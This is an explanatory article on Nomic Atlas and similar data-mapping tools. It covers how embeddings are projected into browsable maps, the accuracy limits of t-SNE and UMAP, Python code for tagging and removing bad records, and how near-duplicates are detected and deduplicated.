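# Nomic Atlas and the use of data maps to inspect datasets

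## What Atlas is and its place among tools for inspecting datasets

Nomic Atlas is a web service, with a Python package, that turns a large collection of texts, images or other items into an interactive two-dimensional map. Items with similar content lie close together, and a user can zoom into a region, search it and read its contents. The company Nomic AI built Atlas for people who have more data than they can read, including those who train or study language models.

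One person spending ten seconds on each document, eight hours a day, every day, would need more than ten years to get through 11 million documents, and many training sets are far larger. Keyword search is fast, but it returns only what the searcher thought to ask for. Someone who suspects that a dataset contains medical records can search for "diagnosis", but they wouldn't know to search for a kind of error they had never imagined. *Atlas Whitepaper*, an undated technical overview from Nomic by Duderstadt, Mulyar and colleagues, makes the same case against relying on databases and full-text search alone.

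A cooking website with 50,000 recipes sent in by readers can illustrate the alternative. A neural network turns each recipe, or data point, into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Because the network has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, banana bread ends up close to banana loaf and far from lentil soup. People can't see several hundred dimensions, so a second step, projection, gives each recipe two coordinates while keeping neighbors together as far as possible. The result is a data map, a scatterplot with a dot for every recipe, where breads are in one region and soups in another. Projection loses some information, as Nomic acknowledges in its introduction to the subject, but it lets the site's owner see the whole collection at once.

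The owner notices a small cluster of dots far from any food, clicks on it, and finds several hundred printer warranties that a faulty upload script added by mistake. The owner would not have found them with a keyword search, having no reason to type "printer". Two readers have also submitted the same banana bread recipe in slightly different words. Their embeddings are almost identical, which makes the two recipes near-duplicates. The owner can then curate the dataset, which means deciding which data points to keep, remove or mark before anyone uses it. In this case, that means deleting the warranties, keeping one banana bread recipe and tagging everything that contains nuts.

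Atlas computes the embeddings for the user, projects them, adds labels, and displays the resulting map in a browser. Users can upload data through a web page or the Python client, a package called "nomic". Since January 2025 they can also use a connector that, according to Nomic (2025), imports datasets from the sharing site Hugging Face in a few clicks. Atlas groups the data points, gives each group a short machine-written topic label, and flags near-duplicates. Users can search by exact pattern or by meaning, draw a lasso around a region, and combine these selections with filters on dates or categories. Nomic says in its changelog that such combinations work on tens of millions of points.

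### From a map of Wikipedia to a public service

Brandon Duderstadt and Andriy Mulyar founded Nomic in 2022. On 17 October that year, they presented a map of English Wikipedia at a workshop of the IEEE visualization conference. In *Mapping Wikipedia with BERT and UMAP* (2022), they called it the first map of all of English Wikipedia. Each dot was an article, positioned according to its text using the language model BERT and the projection method UMAP. They colored the dots by categories that human editors had assigned, but did not use those categories to make the map. Readers can therefore use the colors to judge the method. Where one color fills a region, the text alone was enough to recover a grouping that people had made independently.

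Ten days later Ben Schmidt, a historian who had directed digital humanities at New York University, announced that he was joining Nomic. Schmidt (2022), in *New Directions*, described Atlas as the company's new product, open by invitation only, with a waiting list. He had written Deepscatter, a library that draws very large scatterplots in a web browser, and had met the two founders through their contributions to it. Atlas ran on Nomic's modified copy of Deepscatter, to which the company was adding search, selection and filtering. *WizMap* (2023), a paper on a rival tool, credits Deepscatter with letting users explore billions of embedding points in two dimensions.

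By May 2023 outsiders were writing about Atlas as an ordinary online tool. Google Maps Mania (2023), a blog about interactive maps, pointed readers to an Atlas map of questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, made with embeddings from Google's Vertex AI. The public service therefore seems to have opened between late October 2022 and May 2023, though these accounts don't include an exact launch date. When Nomic announced its Series A, a round of venture funding, it had a team of four and said that engineers from Google, Hugging Face, Scale AI and Nvidia had mapped data with Atlas. That list comes from the company itself and is little evidence of how much anyone relied on the maps.

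In 2025 Duderstadt and others at Nomic extended the Wikipedia project to every language edition, mapping about 61 million data points, compared with some six million for English alone. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Nomic AI's NOMAD Projection uses Enterprise Datasets to Visually Map Multilingual Wikipedia*, they released the embeddings openly and developed a new projection method, NOMAD, to draw the map.

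### What each tool lets a person find

Several other tools draw data maps, and they differ mostly in what users can do with the map. The oldest in common use is the Embedding Projector (2016), which became popular as part of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. It shows embeddings in two or three dimensions, offers a choice of projection methods and lists the nearest neighbors of a chosen point. This suits model developers who want to check whether the embeddings make sense, for instance whether "Paris" is near "London". WizMap (2023) is better for getting an overview of a large collection. It summarizes regions in more detail as the user zooms in, and it handles millions of points in the browser. Users first have to make the embeddings and the projection themselves, with any technique they choose.

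DataMapPlot (2023) is mainly for presenting maps rather than searching them, and makes attractive static or lightly interactive plots for papers and posters. Latent Scope (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to let users search and group data by features that a person may be able to interpret. These networks re-express an embedding as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

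The tool most easily confused with Nomic's is Embedding Atlas, a separate product that Apple released as open source in 2025. Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Atlas*, built it around linking the map to the rest of the data. In their example, an imaginary analyst loads 196,630 wine reviews. Charts beside the map show that most of the wines come from the United States, and selecting the United States, France and Italy within a range of scores highlights 140,732 reviews. The analyst then uses a chart of price against score to find well-reviewed cheap bottles and export them. InfoQ (2025), in *Embedding Atlas*, reported that users don't need to upload their data to an outside service. Larger datasets require a database server, according to Ren and colleagues, but users can run it themselves.

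Nomic Atlas was one of the five rivals in Apple's feature comparison. Two of the paper's authors checked each tool against eight features:

- fast drawing of large data
- charts and tables linked to the map
- automatic clustering and labeling
- density contours
- live search with nearest neighbors
- optional computation in the browser
- flexible import
- use inside other software

They left out tools that are little more than a scatterplot from a general plotting library, because those slow down at a few thousand points. They found that most competing tools could handle large datasets, but none offered labeling, contours and search together, and almost all needed a server for computation.

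This comparison is useful as a checklist of features but is weak evidence about which tool is better. Ren and colleagues took the features from their own design and counted a rival's support as partial when it covered only a subset of what Embedding Atlas does, so Embedding Atlas was almost certain to come out ahead. They ran no user study. Their general remark that the other tools concentrate on rendering and do not visualize other metadata also fits Nomic Atlas poorly, because Nomic lists column filters and a date slider among the functions of its maps.

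Ren and colleagues measured how fast Embedding Atlas draws synthetic datasets of increasing size, using a laptop with Apple's M1 Pro chip and a view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels. It held 60 frames per second, which looks smooth, up to 4 million points, and managed 25 with more than 10 million. In the mode that draws density contours, enlarging the view to 3,840 by 2,160 pixels reduced the rate from 46 to 33 frames per second with 5 million points. These are good figures for a laptop, but the benchmark did not include Nomic Atlas or any other competing tool, so it cannot support the paper's claim that Embedding Atlas runs more smoothly than earlier work.

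Other tools count text instead of mapping it. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2023) presents a platform built on counting and searching, and uses it for sixteen analyses of ten large text collections. The platform can process more than 35 terabytes on a standard compute node. The analyses showed that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open training set for language models, were duplicates. *Infini-gram* (Liu et al., 2024) presents an index of 5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, so a program can count them by finding only the first and the last. This takes milliseconds for phrases of any length.

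If the owner of the recipe site wants to know how often a particular sentence occurs, infini-gram gives an exact number, which a map can't do. A pattern search also immediately finds a single leaked phone number among millions of documents, where a map would show it as one dot among many. But a search for an exact phrase misses the banana bread recipe that someone has reworded, and it would never have led the owner to the printer warranties. Someone checking a training set seriously would want both kinds of tool, and would probably start with the map to learn what to count.

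The table sets the tools side by side. No shared test stands behind the scale figures, which come mostly from each tool's own makers.

| Tool | Reported scale | Where it runs | Code | Search and duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Projector | No figure | Browser | Open | Nearest neighbors of a point |
| WizMap | Millions of points | Browser | Open | Text search, summaries of regions |
| DataMapPlot | No figure | User's machine | Open | Mainly for display |
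| Latent Scope | No figure | User's machine | Open | Search and clustering by learned features |
| Embedding Atlas (Apple) | Over 10 million points | Browser, notebook or user's own server | Open | Live search, nearest neighbors |
| Nomic Atlas | 100 to 100 million points | Nomic's servers, viewed in a browser | Partly open | Search by pattern or meaning, near-duplicates |
| What's In My Big Data | Over 35 terabytes | User's own computers | Open | Exact counts and search, duplicate documents |
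| infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens | Public website or user's machine | Public Python package | Exact counts of phrases of any length |

### Convenience, dependence and the present state of the service

The reason to use Nomic Atlas was always its convenience. Nomic offered maps of up to 100 million data points on *Unstructured Data*, its landing page for the service, with 250,000 included in the entry plan. Users needed no graphics processor or knowledge of projection methods, and they could share a finished map with colleagues through a link.

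In exchange, users depended on Nomic. They had to send their data to its servers unless they arranged on-premises hosting, although access controls kept private maps private. At one point Nomic withdrew the function for updating an existing index, citing critical flaws, and told customers to write to support for news of its return. Duderstadt and colleagues also say that a young venture-backed company cannot disclose many of the technical details, so an outside researcher who can view an Atlas map may not be able to rebuild it exactly. Nomic did release its embedding models. It also describes Deepscatter as open source, but the license that Schmidt announced in 2022 requires commercial users to buy permission, so it is not open source in the usual sense.

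That dependence has become more serious because Nomic has changed its business. The company was still advertising Atlas in September 2025. On 3 November 2025 Mulyar, as chief executive, announced that Nomic would now build AI systems for architecture, engineering and construction, fields whose drawings and specifications general-purpose models read badly. The announcement by Nomic (2025) does not mention Atlas. On 3 September 2026 Nomic (2026) reported that two engineering and design firms, Aurecon and Arcadis, had become strategic investors, and that Aurecon was extending access to its 6,700 staff. Duderstadt, a founder of Nomic, has left and now runs a company called Calcifer Computing, according to byemarianne's *Mapping the Terrain*, an undated write-up of lectures that was online by May 2026.

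It is unclear whether Atlas still accepts new datasets or whether its old public maps still open. Nomic's product page in November 2026 covered agents that review drawings and check building codes. Nomic's *Plans*, on 5 December 2026, listed uploads, an agent, workflows and projects for individual customers. Neither page mentioned data maps or announced a closure. Duderstadt showed an Atlas map of Wikipedia in one of the lectures, but the write-up gives no date for it. A team choosing a tool now would be safer with one it can run itself, and anyone who cites an Atlas map as evidence should keep a copy of the underlying data.

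## How Atlas turns a dataset into a map

Atlas builds a data map in four steps, which Nomic's *Key Terms* lists as vectorization, two-dimensional layout, annotation and presentation. Vectorization produces the embeddings, and layout is Nomic's name for projection. To show what each step does, this section follows the headline "The Fed Is Poised to Cut Rates Again," which comes from a handful of example news stories in Nomic's *Topic Modeling*.

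### One headline, from text to labeled dot

A neural network, Nomic Embed, converts the headline into an embedding of 768 numbers. Nomic trained the network by contrastive learning on millions of pairs of related texts, which moved the embeddings of each pair together and those of unrelated texts apart. The Fed headline's embedding should therefore be close to those of other stories about interest rates, even ones that don't mention the Fed. For images, Atlas uses a companion network, Nomic Embed Vision, which Nomic trained to match the text embeddings.

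Users can instead upload embeddings from any other model, which makes sense for a specialist collection whose distinctions a general model would miss. According to Nomic's *Datasets and Maps*, to search by meaning they then have to embed the query with the same model, and they also have to choose which text column Atlas uses to write topic labels. The choice of model affects every later step, because each one depends on the embeddings.

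Projection then gives the headline two coordinates. According to Nomic's *Dimensionality Reduction*, Atlas by default uses UMAP for datasets of fewer than 50,000 points and the company's own method, Nomic Project, for larger ones. But according to a post in Nomic's series on data mapping, Nomic Project lays out every dataset. Users can also set the method, and it would be helpful for anyone who publishes an Atlas map to record which one produced it.

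To annotate the map, Atlas groups the embeddings into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones. It does this in the original space of several hundred dimensions, so a poor projection doesn't affect the clusters. In Nomic's illustration, the Fed headline falls into a cluster with a story about American pressure on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and another about the retailer Pier 1 closing stores. A language model labels the cluster "Economy and Jobs". Real datasets get two or three levels of topic labels, and the narrower ones appear as the user zooms in, so the Fed story might also come under "Personal finance".

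The Binance story is mostly about regulation, and "Economy and Jobs" fits it only loosely. Nomic invented this example to explain the idea, so it doesn't show how good the labels are on real data. *Embeddings and projection*, from the rival MIT map tool Mantis, advises users to treat a machine-written label as a hypothesis and to read some of the points beneath it. That is sensible advice for Atlas too, where a map's administrators can correct a bad label by hand.

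### Why a browser can show millions of points

Deepscatter displays the map, and the main difficulty is the amount of data. Schmidt demonstrated the library on about 1.8 billion stars recorded by the European Space Agency's Gaia mission. Three million of them take about 200 megabytes after compression, so at that rate the whole set would take about 120 gigabytes. That is too much to download just to look at a chart, and an ordinary screen has only about two million pixels to draw it with.

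Deepscatter therefore works from tiles that the map's maker has prepared in advance. The top tile covers the whole map and holds about 65,000 points, enough to give a rough picture. It can be divided into up to four tiles, each covering a quarter of the area and holding further points, and each of these can be divided in the same way. This structure is called a quadtree. When the user zooms in, the browser fetches only the tiles under the current view. The tree branches further in crowded regions than in empty ones, so the tiles each hold about the same number of points. With the fixed grid of an ordinary online map, the browser would have to request thousands of files containing a few points each.

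The file format also saves time. Each tile is an Apache Arrow file, which stores numbers in a binary form that the browser can copy straight to the graphics processor without first converting them from text. The graphics processor then draws the dots through WebGL, a standard that lets web pages use it. The processor also does most of the recoloring and filtering, and these changes look smooth because it works on many points at once.

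The first view of a very large map contains only some of the points, and the Fed headline may not load until the user zooms in on its region. If the points in the top tile were drawn at random from 60 million, a cluster of 500 would contribute about half a point to it on average. Someone looking for small pockets of bad data therefore has to zoom in or search.

### What Nomic has not disclosed

Nomic has been open about the embeddings. In *Nomic Embed*, Nussbaum describes a release of the embedding model's weights, training code and full training data, from which others can rebuild it. Nomic has disclosed less about the layout. In the whitepaper, Duderstadt and colleagues explain that projection methods differ mainly in how they score closeness among the embeddings, how they score closeness on the map, and how they search for a good arrangement. They say Nomic Project's choices on all three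 improve speed, size and quality, but they don't say what those choices are or give details of the language model that writes the labels. They hoped to release more over time.

Nomic's public evidence for Nomic Project is mostly a demonstration on 70,000 images of handwritten digits. *See Your Data With Dimensionality Reduction* shows that the method separated the ten digits and grouped sevens with a bar through them separately, but it gives no accuracy scores. Nomic also reports that computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of points.

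In May 2025, *NOMAD Projection* (Duderstadt, Nussbaum and van der Maaten, 2025) gave a much fuller account of a layout method, with formulas, code and benchmarks. Laurens van der Maaten co-invented t-SNE, on which most later layout methods build. Neither the paper nor Nomic's documentation shows whether the Atlas service ever ran NOMAD, and copies of the documentation from August and September 2026 still name Nomic Project. The rest of this section therefore describes Nomic's best-documented layout method, which may not be the one behind a given Atlas map.

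### How NOMAD arranges the points

The method begins with a list of each point's nearest neighbors among the embeddings. On the map, every point is attached to its neighbors by imaginary springs that pull, while other springs push it away from points picked at random, known as noise points. The closeness of two points on the map is

q = 1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance between them. Two points in the same place have a closeness of 1, and the value falls toward 0 as they separate. For a point and one of its neighbors, the layout loss is

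−log( q_neighbor / (q_neighbor + sum of q_noise) )

with the natural logarithm. The fraction is the probability of picking the true neighbor out of a line-up that includes the noise points, if closeness on the map were the only clue. A good map makes the neighbor easy to pick, and the loss is then near zero.

Suppose the neighbor is at distance 1, so that q = 0.5, and two noise points are at distance 3, with q = 0.1 each. The fraction is 0.5/0.7 and the loss is 0.336. Moving the neighbor in to distance 0.5 raises its q to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 0.223. Keeping the neighbor at distance 1 and moving both noise points out to distance 4 instead lowers the loss to 0.211. The program starts from a simple linear projection, principal component analysis, and makes many small moves like these, in steps that shrink to zero by the end.

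The same arithmetic explains a weakness of such maps. With the noise points at distance 30, the loss is about 0.004, and doubling the distance to 60 lowers it by only 0.003. Once two groups are well apart, the formula barely constrains the distance between them.

This part of the method comes from InfoNC-t-SNE, an existing variant of t-SNE. InfoNC-t-SNE is hard to scale because a dataset of tens of millions of points doesn't fit in the memory of one graphics chip, and if the points are spread over several chips, each chip constantly needs positions stored on another. NOMAD gets around this by first dividing the embeddings into clusters and looking for a point's neighbors only within its own cluster. Each chip receives whole clusters, so the pulling springs never run between chips. Closer neighbors pull harder, based only on their rank. With ten neighbors, the nearest counts about two and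 a half times as much as the tenth.

For the pushing springs, NOMAD replaces the individual noise points in a distant cluster with the cluster's mean position, counted once for each point it replaces. The chips then need to exchange only these means, once per pass through the data. For example, two noise points in the same direction, at distances 2 and 4, have closeness values of 0.2 and 0.059, which sum to 0.259. Their mean is at distance 3, and counting it twice gives 0.2, which is 23% too low. At distances 20 and 22, the error is less than 1%, so the approximation works well for the remote clusters that make up most of a large map.

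Duderstadt and colleagues also state a theorem that NOMAD's loss is never lower than the loss it replaces. Their proof relies on an approximation, and the bound fails in the small example above. With the neighbor at distance 1, the exact loss is 0.417 and NOMAD's is 0.336. The paper's abstract calls the bound approximate, and the failure probably matters little in practice. The benchmarks are better evidence of whether the shortcut does any harm.

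### Speed and accuracy in the published tests

The largest benchmark used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) had already mapped 21 million PubMed abstracts with OpenTSNE, which runs on ordinary processors.

| Method | Hardware | Neighborhood preservation at 10 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSNE | 16 Xeon processors | 6.2% | 8 hours |
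| NOMAD | 8 H100 graphics chips | 6.1% (± 0.3) | 1.47 hours |
| RapidsUMAP | 1 H100 graphics chip | Ran out of memory | No result |
| t-SNE-CUDA | 1 H100 graphics chip | Ran out of memory | No result |

NOMAD was 5.4 times as fast as OpenTSNE at about the same accuracy. But it ran on eight H100s, which cost far more than OpenTSNE's sixteen ordinary processors, so much of the speedup comes from the hardware. The rival methods' memory failures aren't a permanent limit. NVIDIA, which makes RapidsUMAP, describes a way to split UMAP's neighbor search across several chips, using clusters much as NOMAD does.

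On two smaller datasets, research papers from arXiv and photographs from ImageNet, NOMAD matched or beat both rivals when it ran for long enough. Duderstadt and colleagues also measured how well the maps kept their overall shape. They repeatedly picked three points at random and checked whether the distances between them had the same order on the map as among the embeddings. Using several chips made NOMAD faster and improved neighborhood preservation, but slightly reduced this global accuracy. They think this is because dividing the data into clusters removes the springs that would have positioned the clusters relative to one another.

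The main demonstration was a map of multilingual Wikipedia. Laying out its roughly 60 million points took about 5.8 hours on eight H100s. The embeddings came from BGE-M3, another organization's model. The paper gives no accuracy score for this map and relies instead on examples from selected regions.

### What six percent means

Neighborhood preservation of 6% at 10 means that, on average, only 0.6 of a paper's ten nearest neighbors among the embeddings are still among its ten nearest on the map. At least 38% of the papers must therefore have kept none. This is bad for some purposes. For example, someone who clicks on a dot and assumes that the dots touching it are the most similar papers in the collection will usually be wrong.

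The map preserves regions much better. González-Márquez and colleagues gave papers one of 38 labels based on the journal's title, such as "surgery" for papers in *Annals of Surgery*. They then predicted each paper's label from the most common label among its ten nearest neighbors. The predictions were right 69.7% of the time with the original embeddings and 62.6% with the map, compared with 4.3% by chance. A paper on knee surgery has thousands of similar papers among the 21 million, and the map mostly replaces one similar neighbor with another. The test covered only the 34% of papers that received a label, and the labels are broad, so it supports using the map to identify fields more than to make fine distinctions.

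Dataset size seems to partly explain the low figure. *A Large Language Model–Powered Map of Metabolomics Research* used the same embedding model on 80,656 papers, and its t-SNE map kept 33% of nearest neighbors. UMAP, the method Atlas uses by default for small datasets, kept 14%.

A better algorithm cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose a survey article closely resembles ten specialist articles, none of which resembles any other. On a flat map, at most five points can lie within a given distance of a center and still be more than that distance from each other. The map must therefore place some of the ten too far from the survey or too close together, as false neighbors. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved a general version of this in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. For the vast majority of possible patterns of neighbors, the number of dimensions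 needed to keep neighbors close and others apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Real text is not a random pattern and may be easier to flatten than their typical case, but reducing hundreds of dimensions to two is certain to introduce some errors.

### Distances, gaps and cluster sizes

The sharpest criticism of these maps has come from biology, where researchers use t-SNE and UMAP to plot cells by gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) built a method that forces any dataset into the shape of an elephant. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better. They concluded that such plots are a poor way to explore data, because a viewer can't tell which features are real.

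Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the test and got the same result, but objected that it measured only distances and spread. They checked whether a cell's neighbors on the plot were of its own type, which was true more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP and less than 62% for the elephant plot. Berens and Kobak also worked on the PubMed map and have a stake in the answer, but their argument is convincing, and they concede the main point about distances. The two sides disagree about whether a plot that distorts distances is still worth looking at, but it is clearly useful for finding a batch of printer warranties among recipes.

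Gaps between clusters are also unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same amount to every squared distance in a dataset leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged. t-SNE turns squared distances into closeness scores and divides each score by the point's total. Adding a constant shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so the division cancels it. Suppose a dataset has two clusters, with squared distances of 1 within them and 4 between them, so points in the other cluster are twice as far away. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104. Points in the other cluster are now only 1.5% farther away, yet t-SNE can draw the same two well-separated clusters. The proofs are about t-SNE, but NOMAD's springs depend only on the rank of each neighbor, so there is no reason to trust its gaps more.

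They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point far away from all the others, however extreme it is in the data. In their experiments, outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. Several hundred printer warranties will probably form their own island, but someone cleaning the data may miss a single one among the soups. The size of an island partly depends on the settings. Atlas lets users adjust how tightly UMAP packs the points, so the same cluster can look compact or sprawling.

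Lause and colleagues insist that suspicions formed from the map be checked against the original data. Atlas's Python client can fetch a point's nearest neighbors in the original embeddings, rather than on the map. To check whether a cluster was isolated, González-Márquez and colleagues counted how many of its members' nearest neighbors in the embeddings belonged to the same cluster. If most of them lie outside it, the gap on the map is an artifact.

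### When the embedding is wrong

That check catches projection errors, but the embeddings can also be wrong. In the Greek mythology area of the Wikipedia map, Duderstadt and colleagues found articles about Homer next to clusters of Dutch and Hungarian articles on the classification of frogs. When they compared the original embeddings, Homer was closer to a genus of frogs than to the *Iliad*, so the mistake came from the embedding model, BGE-M3, rather than from NOMAD's layout. They suspect that the model confused the Greek roots of scientific names with Greek subject matter.

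A different embedding model might have placed the frog articles elsewhere, but a better projection would not have. A list of nearest neighbors would not have exposed the error to someone who trusted the embeddings, because the frog articles were on that list. Finding the error took a person who knew that Homer did not write about frogs. Even that knowledge is not entirely reliable, because articles on the *Batrachomyomachia*, an ancient parody of the *Iliad* in which frogs go to war with mice, lay between the two clusters.

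## Finding duplicates and cleaning data with the Python client

The recipe site's owner still has to remove the printer warranties and the extra banana bread. A program uploads the data to Atlas, a person marks the bad points on the map, and the program reads the marks and saves a copy of the data without those points. The steps below follow Nomic's documentation, though it is unclear whether the service still accepts new datasets.

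### Uploading the recipes and reading the topics

After installing the Python client with `pip install nomic` and logging in with a key, the owner needs only a few lines of code:

```python
from nomic import AtlasDataset

dataset = AtlasDataset("recipes", unique_id_field="id", is_public=False)
dataset.add_data(recipes)
atlas_map = dataset.create_index(indexed_field="text")
```

`AtlasDataset` returns an empty dataset, or the existing one if the owner's organization already has a dataset with that name. Nomic makes new datasets public by default, so anyone with private data has to set `is_public=False`. `add_data` uploads the table of recipes. `create_index` computes the embeddings, layout and topic labels in Atlas and returns the map. Older tutorials use `AtlasProject` and `map_text`, which Nomic replaced in version 3.0 of the client.

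The owner can then read the topic labels with `atlas_map.topics.df`, which returns a table with a row for each data point and a column for each depth. Nomic's *Map Resources* shows a sample from 117,243 product listings. One listing has the label "Women's Fashion (3)" at depth 1, "Footwear (14)" at depth 2 and "Women's Sandals" at depth 3. Other listings have odd labels, such as "Phone Protector" for blues music and "Lighting Replacement" for garden hoses. The narrow labels in this sample make more sense than the broad ones, probably because a broad label covers thousands of unrelated products. Anyone filtering by topic would do better to start from the deepest level.

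Another function, `get_topic_density`, counts the data points in each topic between two dates. If all the warranties arrived in the same week, for example, the owner would know when the upload script went wrong.

### Selecting, tagging and saving a clean copy

Users then select points in the browser. Besides the searches, filters and lasso, Nomic's *Data Map Controls* describes a tool for selecting points one by one. Users can combine selections with "any", which keeps points in at least one of them, or "all", which keeps only points in every one. An example in Nomic's *Collaborative Data Tagging* combines a search of Wikipedia for "New York" with a lasso around the newspaper region to select New York newspapers.

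The recipe owner might lasso the cluster of warranties, search for "warranty" to catch any that ended up elsewhere, and combine the two selections with "any". The search could also pick up a cake recipe that mentions a stand mixer's warranty, so the owner would tag the whole selection "warranty" and then remove the tag from that recipe. Only people with edit rights can add tags, and each colleague's tags appear under that colleague's name. A program can also add or remove tags by data point ID, so the owner could run a separate spelling checker and view its results on the map.

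The map doesn't always separate good data from bad. When Nomic mapped 50,000 scanned newspaper texts, Atlas grouped classified advertisements in a cluster called "Housing", including some in which the scanning software had misread the word "Classified". The embeddings captured the meaning of the texts despite these errors, so the damaged texts appeared among the clean ones. Someone still had to read them to find and tag the errors.

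Once the tags are in place, the owner goes back to Python:

```python
bad_ids = atlas_map.tags.get_datums_in_tag("warranty")
old = atlas_map.data.df
clean = old[~old["id"].isin(bad_ids)]

new_dataset = AtlasDataset("recipes-clean", unique_id_field="id", is_public=False)
new_dataset.add_data(clean)
new_dataset.create_index(indexed_field="text")
```

The first line returns a list of IDs and the second returns the original table. The third keeps every row whose ID is not on the list, and the rest uploads those rows as a new dataset with its own map. Nomic's *How to Curate Your Data with Atlas* recommends the same procedure. Nomic has deprecated the function for deleting points from an existing dataset, but working on a copy is safer anyway, because the original stays intact if you lassoed too many points.

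### How Atlas groups near-duplicates

Atlas checks for near-duplicates by default whenever it builds a map. According to Nomic's *Duplicate Detection*, it groups points whose embeddings are close together and assigns each point one of three classes. A point alone in its group is a singleton. In a larger group, one arbitrary point becomes the retention candidate and the rest become deletion candidates.

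`atlas_map.duplicates.df` returns each point's class and group number, and `atlas_map.duplicates.deletion_candidates()` returns the IDs to remove. The owner can use those IDs in place of `bad_ids` in the code above. The `duplicate_cutoff` setting, 0.1 by default, controls how close points must be to count as duplicates. A larger value merges looser matches.

Duderstadt and colleagues say in the Atlas whitepaper that the system implements SemDeDup, a method from researchers at Meta and Stanford (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023). SemDeDup computes embeddings with an existing model and sorts them into thousands of clusters. It then compares every pair within a cluster by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, the method keeps the item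 least similar to the center of the cluster.

Clustering saves time. Checking every pair among 440 million images would take about 190 quadrillion comparisons, and checking only within 50,000 clusters took about 40,000 times fewer. But the method misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on LAION-440M, a collection of captioned images from the web. One cluster contained about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on reduced versions of the collection. Removing 37% of the images did not lower CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Removing half lowered it only from 68.7% to 68.3% and halved the training time. The gains were smaller for C4, a collection of web text that its makers had already partly deduplicated. Language models trained on reduced versions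 of C4 could match the original performance with 10% to 15% less computation, but these models were small even by 2023 standards.

They also found that accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points whether they kept the least typical duplicate, the most typical or a random one. Atlas's arbitrary choice is probably harmless for training a model on web images. It is less suitable for the recipe site, where one of the two banana bread recipes may have the corrected oven temperature. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a project on mathematical proofs, ranks its sources and keeps the copy from the better one. An Atlas user can do the same by downloading the duplicate groups and using Python to choose which items to keep.

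### Three banana breads and two cutoffs

Suppose the site has a plain banana bread recipe, a reworded version of it, and a version of the reworded recipe with walnuts. Suppose also that the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) is 0.04 between the plain and reworded recipes, 0.09 between the reworded and walnut recipes, and 0.15 between the plain and walnut recipes. Nomic doesn't specify which distance its cutoff uses, but cosine distance would be the natural choice for an implementation of SemDeDup.

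At a cutoff of 0.2, every pair is close enough to match, so Atlas would keep one recipe and mark two for deletion, provided all three were already in the same cluster. At 0.1, the plain and walnut recipes are too far apart to match directly, but each matches the reworded one. The result then depends on how Atlas forms groups, and Nomic's documentation doesn't state the rule.

| Possible grouping rule | Recipes deleted at 0.1 | Recipes deleted at 0.2 |
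|---|---|---|
| Join any texts linked by a chain of close pairs | 2 | 2 |
| Group texts only if every pair is close | 1 | 2 |
| Go through the texts in order and drop any that is close to one already kept | 2 if the reworded recipe comes first, otherwise 1 | 2 |

Other projects use different rules. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) joins chains of similar texts, while *DecomposeRL* (2026) keeps the first text and drops later ones close to it. If Atlas joins chains, it could keep the plain recipe and delete the walnut one, even though they are further apart than the cutoff. Such chains can get long in a big dataset. Before deleting anything, the owner should sort the table by group number and read some of the largest groups.

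### Texts that are similar but not duplicates

Two texts can have nearly the same embedding and still differ in an important detail. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) tested a common embedding model, E5-base, on pairs of short factual statements. Paraphrases consistently had a similarity above 0.95, but so did some pairs in which one statement negated the other, and some that differed only in a date or quantity. On a recipe site, "contains nuts" and "contains no nuts" could be such a pair.

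A stricter cutoff would also discard the real paraphrases, so the project instead added fixed rules that check whether negations and numbers agree before two statements are merged. An Atlas user could apply a similar check to each group of duplicates in Python.

The similarity threshold is also hard to choose. *CREDENCE* (2026) measured the share of factual claims that a system flagged as redundant at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.92 to 0.80 raised the share by 10 to 11 percentage points, but many of the extra matches were distinct claims on the same topic. At 0.95, the system missed real duplicates such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y". *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which looked for copies of test problems in training data, found that a much lower threshold, between 0.5 and 0.6, worked best.

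These figures differ so much partly because each embedding model spreads its scores differently, as *CuraWeb* (2026) points out. The example settings for NVIDIA's version of SemDeDup use a cutoff of 0.01, ten times stricter than the Atlas default, but this is weak evidence about which tool deletes more. Anyone who changes the embedding model in Atlas should check the cutoff again. With a multilingual model, a Spanish translation may count as a near-duplicate of the English original, and removing duplicates could then remove much of the text in one language.

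Older methods compare the words themselves. Exact deduplication gives each text a short fingerprint, called a hash, and keeps only one text per hash. It is fast and almost never matches texts that differ, but it misses a copy with a single extra space. MinHash can also find near-duplicates. It breaks each text into short overlapping pieces and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces across both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing training samples whose Jaccard similarity to another sample is at least 0.95, or at least 0.80 if one of the two belongs to an evaluation. It acknowledges that the method misses paraphrases and translations.

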